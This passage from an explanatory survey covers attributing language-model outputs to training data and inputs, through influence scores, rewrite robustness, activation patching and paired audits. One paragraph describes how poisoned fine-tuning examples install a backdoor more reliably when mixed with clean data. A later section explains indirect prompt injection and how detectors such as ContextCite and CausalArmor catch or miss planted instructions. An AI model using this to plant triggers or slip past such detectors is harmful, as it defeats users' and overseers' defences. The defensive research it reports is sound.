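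So the linear approximation can work very well, and much of the earlier trouble came from computing it. But fixing the randomness changes the counterfactual, just as replaying a text with the same random draws does. MAGIC predicts what this particular training run would have produced without the examples, whereas TRAK predicts the average over new runs. The test therefore favours MAGIC to some extent. MAGIC also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and it doesn't scale well to many outputs.

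In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why methods that use less compute fail. They taught Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value, so that only the documents containing those facts could be the source. TRAK's top-ranked document was correct about 90% of the time when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10% of its top 50 were correct when each fact had 50. EK-FAC's accuracy fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 did well throughout, partly because the functions had distinctive names.

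Part of this decline could be correct. As with the two sentences that date the bridge, a perfect leave-one-out score would be close to zero for each of 50 documents that state the same fact. But Yu and colleagues also found two faults unrelated to duplication. First, the usual loss multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence keeps only a hundredth of its weight. Often that token is the fact one wants to trace. They removed the factor by using log-odds instead. Second, averaging over a whole document hides the few tokens that matter, so they scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. In one hard case, with 50 documents per fact and an equal number of misleading ones, the two changes raised the share of correct documents found by a simple gradient method from 1% to 100%.

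They then repeated Park and colleagues' removal test on the same collection of facts. When the most examples were removed, switching to log-odds increased TRAK's effect on accuracy from 8% to 40%. With both changes, EK-FAC's effect rose from 30% to 46%. This is better evidence than the results on invented facts, since it measures what the model loses. However, unmodified TRAK had an effect of only 8% here, compared with the 34% that Park and colleagues reported, so the result depends heavily on details of the set-up.

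EK-FAC could fail on Gemma-2B and still succeed here because this task is easier. It involves picking out texts that matter a great deal to one fact, rather than predicting small differences between models that were each trained without a random 1% of the data.

The evidence is thinner for pretraining. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that TrackStar, the method from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), was worse than BM25 at finding texts that state a fact. It also reports another study, of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which fact-supporting documents were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. These results don't show whether the influence scores are wrong, because the top-ranked texts might have caused the output without stating the fact.

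Sindlinger and colleagues pretrained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the relevant data. For reflexive pronouns, for example, they removed the sentences that contain them and trained a second model on the rest. They then looked for test pairs, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", where the full model preferred the correct sentence and the second model did not. This confirms that the removed sentences taught the distinction, so a good tracing method should rank them highly.

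On average, the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the grammatical pattern or fact being traced. The share that did depended on the pattern, the size of the model and the method. Some of the sentences that didn't may still be real causes of the output. In an earlier experiment that Sindlinger and colleagues describe, models still learned phrases like "a beautiful five days" after researchers had removed all such phrases from the training data, because related phrases remained.

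Removal tests at this scale take too much compute for routine use. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) mainly uses a *tail-patch* score, which needs less compute and measures how much a little extra training on the top-ranked examples raises the probability of the output. The paper uses full retraining to check this score.

### Finding bad training examples

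Influence scores are most useful when a person needs them only to decide where to look. Koh and Liang trained a model on records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. Only 24 of the patients were children, and 3 of those had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, so 3 of the remaining 4 had, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the influence scores showed that the four remaining children were 30–40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The model's coefficients did not reveal the cause, since 14 other features had larger coefficients than the indicator for being a child. This is a fair test because the cause was known in advance, as it was when Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola planted "However" in their translation data, but the model was simple.

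Koh and Liang tested a way to find wrong labels by flipping 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam. They ranked the emails by *self-influence*, the estimated effect of removing an example on the model's loss on that same example. A wrongly labelled email conflicts with the others, so the model can fit it only by adjusting to that email in particular. In the example of the mean, self-influence is proportional to the squared gradient, which is 9, 4 and 1 for the first three values and 36 for the value 10. Over 40 repeats, checking the emails with the highest self-influence first repaired the data with fewer checks than starting with the highest loss or picking at random.

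The value 10 may be a correct measurement, and unusual examples cause false alarms in practice. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) illustrates this with two misclassified images.

In that paper's handwritten digit example, all ten of the most harmful training images had flipped labels. In its medical scan example, only three of the ten did, and the others included scans with odd patterns or artefacts.

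Deliberately poisoned data can be even harder to trace, because the harm may not lie in any one example. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a few examples meant to install a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The poisoned examples sometimes failed to install it on their own but worked reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples show the model that the bad behaviour goes with the trigger, not the task. Training on the suspicious examples alone could therefore make them look harmless. A better test is to remove them from the full mixture and retrain.

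## Finding weaknesses with rewrites, irrelevant text and planted instructions

Most of the experiments so far start from an output and look for its causes. Researchers can also make a change that shouldn't matter, such as rephrasing a question or adding an irrelevant sentence, and check whether the output changes. Showing that a model fails this test takes two runs and a comparison of the answers. Finding what in the input or the model caused the failure is much harder, because the model may already have been nearly undecided, so that a small change was enough to switch its answer.

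### How often rewritten questions fail

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attempted both tasks in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*. They used 500 multiple-choice exam questions, each rewritten in six published ways. Some rewrites rearrange the grammar, as in "It was the enzyme that sped up the reaction", and others add text, such as a red herring. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly in the original wording and counted how often it got the rewritten versions wrong.

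| | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions answered correctly | 399 | 428 |
| Rewrites of those questions | 2,394 | 2,568 |
| Rewrites answered wrongly | 193 (8.1%) | 185 (7.2%) |
| Failure rate for the most harmful kind | 11.8% | 10.0% |
| Failure rate for the least harmful kind | 5.0% | 4.9% |

Qwen3-32B gave a wrong answer to at least one rewrite for 93 questions, or 23% of those it had originally answered correctly. Each kind of rewrite exposed 32 of these on average, so a test with one rewrite per question would miss most of them. The rates in the table count only answers that went from right to wrong. Qwen3-32B originally got 101 questions wrong and may have answered some of their rewrites correctly, so its overall accuracy may have fallen by less than the table suggests.

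Some of the rewrites may not have preserved the task. An AI-assisted check of 100 questions labeled all 300 grammatical rewrites and 39 of the other 300 as not preserving it. But changes in meaning don't seem to explain the failures, because among the checked questions that Qwen3-32B had originally answered correctly, it failed 8.6% of the rewrites that passed the check and 7.4% of those that didn't. Hu and colleagues call the labels preliminary because the records show default decisions with exceptions, not a separate review of every rewrite.

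Some changes of wording should change a model's answers. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked three small models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Qwen3-4B correctly labeled 81% of the contradictions with a neutral prompt, 97% with a prompt that emphasized contradiction and 69% with one that emphasized support. The different answers shouldn't count as failures of robustness, because the prompts changed the emphasis of the task.

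### Predicting which rewrites fail

Hu and colleagues predicted failures from three numbers:

- **The answer margin** is the logit of the correct option minus the highest logit among the wrong ones, measured on the original question.
- **The internal difference** is the distance between the hidden states for the original and rewritten questions. They measured it at the last position of the prompt, where a chosen window of layers begins.
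- **The growth** is the same distance at the end of the window divided by the distance at the beginning.

The window ran from layer 52 to layer 54 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and from layer 38 to layer 45 of 60 in Gemma. A logistic regression combined the three numbers into a risk of failure, which was higher for small margins, large differences and strong growth.

They measured the predictor's success by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The predictor reached 0.953 for Qwen3-32B and 0.910 for Gemma, compared with 0.869 and 0.787 for the answer margin alone. Each test used questions and a kind of rewrite that the regression had not seen, so it could not have succeeded by learning that one kind of sentence is risky.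 However, Hu and colleagues had picked the windows using the same collection of questions.

The internal measurements also helped distinguish failed from successful rewrites of the same question, which the original margin cannot do. For 92 questions, Qwen3-32B answered some rewrites correctly and others wrongly. Hu and colleagues paired a failed rewrite with a successful one of the same question, and the failed one had the larger growth in 78% of pairs.

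The results were weaker on ReClor, a set of questions about logical arguments. With the regression fitted to the exam questions, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.926 for Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.956 for the answer margin alone. The predictor also gave an average failure rate of 10.0%, when the actual rate was 2.5%. Replacing the growth with the distance at the end of the window raised the AUROC to 0.978, but Hu and colleagues developed this version after seeing the first result. Only 15 of the 604 rewrites failed, so none of these figures is very precise.

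The predictor is useful for describing what failures have in common, but not as a practical warning system. It requires the correct answer, a run on the original question and a run on the rewrite through layer 54 of 64. At that point, it is just as practical to finish the second run and see whether the answer changed.

Hu and colleagues tested this description by using it to guide a search. A language model rewrote 241 new questions. For three rounds, the search kept the four rewrites of each question with the highest predicted risk and varied them further, without using Qwen3-32B's answers to them. Qwen3-32B failed 20.0% of the selected rewrites, compared with 2.5% of a low-risk control group. The high-risk rewrites showed no common linguistic pattern that would define a new kind of harmful wording. Either fragility depends on how a particular wording combines with a particular question,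 or the search and the grouping of its results were too limited to reveal a pattern.

### Repairing a failed answer

The predictor uses the size of the internal difference but not its direction. Suppose the difference is (2, 0) at the start of the window. One rewrite turns it into (2, 2) and another into (2, −2). Both have grown from a length of 2 to 2.83. If the margin rises with the second number, the first rewrite helps the correct answer and the second hurts it. In general, the difference at the end of the window is

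δ_end = (1 + q) δ_start + r

where q says how much the original difference grew or shrank along its own direction, and r is the new part at right angles to it. The growth depends on the length of r, but its effect on the answer depends on where r points.

To test this, Hu and colleagues paired failed and successful rewrites of the same question. They replaced the direction of r in the failed rewrite with its direction in the successful one, leaving q and all the lengths unchanged. This repaired 33 of 44 failures (75%). Matched random directions repaired about 39%, so many of these failures must have been close to succeeding. The reverse experiment is more convincing. Giving successful rewrites the direction from a failed one made 34% of them fail, compared with about 1% for random directions.

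They next looked for a component inside the window that they could correct. They took the difference between an attention component's outputs on the original question and on the rewrite, and added it during the run on the rewrite. This is activation patching with the original question as the clean run. In the first test, the patch had no clear effect on average, but only three of the 244 rewrites were failures. They therefore revised their rule for choosing a component to focus on failures, and fixed the rule before testing it on 250 new questions.

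The rule selected the attention output at the last position of layer 54. The new questions produced 27 failures, and the patch repaired 13 of them. Random changes of the same size repaired none in 108 attempts, four for each failure. The patch still had no clear benefit across all the rewrites. It moves the model back towards its behaviour on the original question, so it helps when a rewrite has made the answer worse but also undoes improvements.

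A comparison with random directions doesn't show what the patch contains. It might only push the model towards the letter of the correct option. In a small check with relabelled options, the patch did restore an old letter, D, after the correct answer had become B. Hu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the options in four different orders, recalculating the patch for each. They also tried patches from other questions, adjusted to the same size. This gave 37 failures, with four attempts per failure for every control:

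| Patch | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| From the same question | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| From a question with the same correct letter | 10 of 148 (7%) |
| From a question with a different correct letter | 4 of 148 (3%) |
| Random direction | 0 of 148 |

So the letter accounts for only a small part of the repairs. Most of the useful information is specific to the question. It also has to come from a run on the original question, so one couldn't install this repair in a deployed model.

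More importantly, most of the failures in the experiment depended on the rewrite and the order of the options together. The model had answered every one of these questions correctly in all four orders with the original wording. The 37 failures came from 32 rewrites, of which 28 caused a failure in only one order and none did so in all four. A test that used a single order would have found about 9 of the 32 rewrites on average, and it would have made the wording alone look responsible.

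Hu and colleagues also checked how much of a rewrite's effect passes through the patched location. For 601 rewrites, they took the last position's complete hidden state at layer 54 from the run on the rewrite and inserted it into the run on the original question. The rewrites changed the margin by an average of 1.15 in absolute value, and the patch's effect differed from the rewrite's by an average of 0.39. One reason is that later layers also use the other positions, which still carry the original wording. A patch can therefore work at a location that is not the source of the whole failure.

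### Cues when the reasoning stays fixed

Hu and colleagues applied the same measurements to cues that a model's written reasoning doesn't acknowledge. They used maths and health questions that Qwen3-32B had answered with a cue in the prompt. An AI-assisted review found no acknowledgement of the cue in 348 of 690 reasoning texts, which covered 82 questions. The researchers then replayed each of these texts word for word after two prompts. One presented an answer as a cue, and the other contained the same answer as unrelated text. They measured the average log-probability of that answer's tokens.

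For each question they calculated an attribution score from the internal difference between the two runs. They multiplied r by the gradient of the readout, which gives the expected effect of a small change in that direction. Before looking at these questions, they had fixed two criteria for success:

1. The score should correlate with the difference that the cue made to the readout. The correlation was 0.43, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.69, so this criterion was met.
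2. Adding r to the run with the unrelated text should raise the log-probability of the answer on average, as it had on 25 logic questions used for development. The average change was −0.002, with an interval from −0.012 to 0.010, so the causal criterion failed.

Hu and colleagues then noticed that the effects had different signs on different questions, and that the score predicted the sign correctly for 73 of the 82 questions (89%). They label this analysis post hoc because they chose it after the planned test had failed. The effect was negative for 55 questions, so always guessing "negative" would have been right 67% of the time. The score did better than that, but its accuracy is close to what we should expect, because a gradient predicts the effect of any sufficiently small change in the same run, and these changes were small. The result therefore gives little evidence of whether the model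 relied on the cue.

Replaying fixed reasoning also hides the effect a cue has by changing the reasoning. If the cue led the model to write a false statement, that statement appears under both prompts, so its effect on the answer cancels out when the two are compared. A cue could therefore decide the answer and still show almost no effect in this test.

### Combinations of words that change with the format

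Even a change from "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the instructions can change a model's choice. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tried to find out what such a change disturbs. They kept the question the same, altered the format around it and calculated how the words of the question interact under each format. The interaction of a set of words S is

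I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) · v(S′)

The sum runs over every subset S′ of S, including the empty one. v(S′) is the log-odds of the correct answer when only the words in S′ are visible and a mask token replaces the rest of the question. For two words, this is the same formula as for the two sentences that date the bridge. All the interactions plus the score for the fully masked question add up exactly to the model's score on the full question.

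In one question, the model had to choose which of four animals does not lay eggs, and the correct answer was dogs. When the format was altered, the model switched to a wrong answer. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. The combination that connects the negation to the right animal had lost its effect, which identifies the problem much more specifically than the changed answer does.

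To compare models, Qin and colleagues averaged the relative change over all the important interactions:

|I − I′| / ((|I| + |I′|) / 2)

This score is 0 if an interaction stays the same and 2 if it changes sign. The two interactions above score about 0.03 and 2. Across 50 open models and five formats, average scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. A positive interaction would have to fall to less than a quarter of its original size to score 1.27. Models with lower averages also tended to give more consistent answers.

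Four things went with lower sensitivity:

- Models that developers had fine-tuned on instructions were nearly always more stable than the corresponding base models.
- Larger models were more stable than smaller ones in the same series.
- Models that use all their weights for every token were more stable than *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks. Qin and colleagues suggest that a new format may send the same question through different sub-networks.
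- Adding worked examples to the prompt made models more stable, and for most of them the first example helped most.

In each case, the improvement came mainly from interactions among few words. Interactions among many words were initially the least stable and hardly improved.

Arithmetic may explain part of that pattern, because an interaction among k words adds and subtracts 2ᵏ separate readouts. If the format shifted each readout by a small independent amount, the typical shift in the interaction would be 2 times that of a single readout for two words and 32 times for ten. Interactions among many words would then look unstable even if no complicated mechanism had broken down. The masked questions' unnatural text may add to the instability.

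Instability in the interactions is also only loosely connected to actual failures. When the answer changed, about half of the important interactions reversed sign, and only 3–7% kept both their sign and roughly their size (within a factor of two). But most important interactions were also unstable when the answer stayed the same. Qin and colleagues interpret this as hidden instability that comparing answers would miss. It could equally mean that most of the changes are harmless because they cancel out.

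The interactions always add up to the output, so they would account for any change in the score. Testing whether a particular combination is responsible takes a further experiment. For example, one could replace the question about eggs with one about which animal gives birth to live young, and check whether the answer still depends on the format. The analysis can help choose such experiments, but it takes a lot of computation. The egg question and its four options have 13 words, so each format requires 8,192 masked versions. Methods such as SPEX and ProxySPEX would reduce this number by looking only for the few large interactions.

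### Finding a planted instruction

Irrelevant text can also be hostile. An assistant that reads web pages, emails or the results of other programs may follow an instruction that an outsider has planted in them as if the user had written it. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. For the defender it is an attribution problem, because the planted text has to influence the model to do harm, so deleting it should change the output.

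Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether ContextCite, their method of scoring sentences by random deletions, would pick out planted text. They used only cases in which the planted text had worked:

| Model | Planted text | Cases | Ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Written by hand | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | Generated automatically | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | Generated automatically | 91 | 99% | 100% |

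They summarize these results as more than 95%, but two of the three sets fall below that, and the largest set makes up most of the total. One of the misses was a planted instruction that changed only a detail in an otherwise ordinary answer. ContextCite had scored the sentences by their effect on the whole answer, most of which came from the rest of the document. In such cases, it would be better to score sentences by their effect on the suspicious statement alone.

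Another apparent miss may have been correct. Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a man who had set himself on fire in protest, rather than to the planted text. The model also refused without the planted text, so the sentence about the man probably caused the refusal.

Every document in these tests contained planted text, so the tests can't measure how often ContextCite would raise a false alarm. ContextCite always ranks some sentence first, even in a harmless document. The ranking can help someone who already suspects a response find which sentences to check, but a detector would also need a way to determine whether anything is wrong.

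Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, base that decision on a comparison with the user's request. Their system checks an assistant only when it proposes an action that could do damage, such as sending a message or writing a file. It deletes the user's request and each untrusted source in turn and measures

influence of X = [log p(action | everything) − log p(action | everything except X)] / number of tokens in the action

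It then flags a source if

influence of the source > influence of the request − τ

With τ = 0, the system flags any source that influences the action more than the request does. A higher τ makes it more suspicious. These invented cases show how the rule works when τ is 0:

| Situation | Influence of the request | Influence of the web page | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for an email to a colleague | 0.80 | 0.10 | No |
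| The page contains a planted instruction to send an email | 0.05 | 2.00 | Yes |
| The user asks to pay the invoice on the page | 0.60 | 1.10 | Yes |

The last case is a false alarm. The user wants the payment, but the amount and the account number come from the page, so the page has a large and legitimate influence on the action. In the harmless tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that use tools, Kim and colleagues found that the user's request usually had more influence than any source. The rate of false alarms in practice will depend on how often people ask an assistant to act on the contents of a document.

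When CausalArmor flags an action, it makes the assistant decide again instead of blocking the action. First, a second model removes instructions from the flagged source, and the system hides the reasoning that the assistant has written since it read that source. It hides this reasoning because it may repeat the planted instruction, and Hao and colleagues found that models often follow orders that appear in their own reasoning. A false alarm therefore causes some delay and perhaps the loss of a few details that the second model wrongly removes.

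The check takes fairly little compute. With ten untrusted sources, it needs 12 versions of the context, which a smaller model such as Gemma-3-12B can process in a single batch. Using a smaller model assumes that it responds to the sources much as the large one does. AttriBoT's results support this assumption for questions about documents, but an instruction that influences one model may not affect another, so the assumption needs separate testing for planted text.

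On AgentDojo and a second benchmark, DoomArena, Kim and colleagues report that almost no attacks succeeded, while the assistant remained nearly as useful and as fast as one without a defence. They also prove a limit on the risk:

probability of a harmful action ≤ T · m · exp(−(β + γ))

Here T is the number of steps, m is the number of harmful actions available, β measures how strongly the model prefers the right action without any untrusted text, and γ measures how much the cleaned text favours that action. With 10 steps, 5 harmful actions and β + γ = 10, the limit is about 0.2%. With β + γ = 3, it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. The proof assumes that the cleaned text no longer favours the harmful action, so it doesn't show that the detector finds the planted text.

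According to Kim and colleagues, the 2025 detector MELON similarly compares the assistant's decision with the one the assistant would make without the user's request. If the two agree, something other than the request is probably driving the action. They group MELON with defences that can slow an assistant down even when there is no attack. *AttriGuard* (2026) also relies on tracing what caused an assistant's tool calls.

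All these detectors need a low false-alarm rate because attacks are rare in ordinary use. Suppose one action in 10,000 follows a planted instruction, and a detector catches every attack but also flags 1% of harmless actions. It will raise about 100 false alarms for each real attack. Leave-one-out can also miss an instruction that two sources repeat, but a defender can catch this with one extra run that removes all untrusted sources together.

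### Paired audits of realistic decisions

Auditors can use paired inputs to test a model's decisions that affect people. They can change only the name on a CV, or vary the non-clinical wording of a request for medical advice, as Gourabathina and colleagues did in 2025. The method is the same as for rewritten exam questions, but there is often no agreed correct answer, so auditors check whether the model treats both versions the same way.

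An average can hide much of what such an audit finds. Suppose a model screens 1,000 CVs, each under two names, with these results:

| | Interview with the second name | No interview with the second name |
|---|---|---|
| Interview with the first name | 440 | 60 |
| No interview with the first name | 60 | 440 |

Each name gets 500 interviews, so there is no average difference, yet the outcome differs between the names for 120 applicants. To check whether the names cause this, the auditor should run each CV twice without changing it. If about 120 decisions still differ, the model is simply inconsistent. If hardly any do, the names affect decisions about individual applicants, but the effects cancel out overall.

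Suppose instead that 80 applicants lose an interview with the second name and 40 gain one. If the name made no difference, these two numbers would typically differ by about 11, the square root of 120. A difference of 40 is therefore strong evidence that the model favours the first name.

A paired audit cannot detect a mistake that the model makes on both versions of a message. If a model tells a patient with a dangerous symptom to stay at home no matter how the message is worded, the audit will find perfect consistency. A doctor has to judge what the right advice is to find the error.

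The result also depends on which cue the auditor changes. A name may suggest an applicant's sex, ethnic background, age and social class, so if the model's output differs between two names, the auditor can't tell which of these caused the difference. Changing the name may also have no effect if the rest of the CV still conveys the same information as the original name.

Hu and colleagues' result on option order suggests another gap. If most failures occur only when a particular wording is combined with a particular layout, an audit that uses one template will miss many of them. Auditors should therefore repeat the same pairs with the CV sections in a different order, or with different instructions to the model, and report how many differences persist.

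Finally, testing the model alone leaves out the rest of the system. If a recruiter reads only the 20 CVs with the highest scores, a name that lowers the score by 0.02 can push an applicant near the cutoff out of the top 20 but makes no difference to applicants far from it. To measure this harm, the auditor has to run the full ranking with realistic groups of applicants, because whether an applicant makes the top 20 also depends on everyone else's score.
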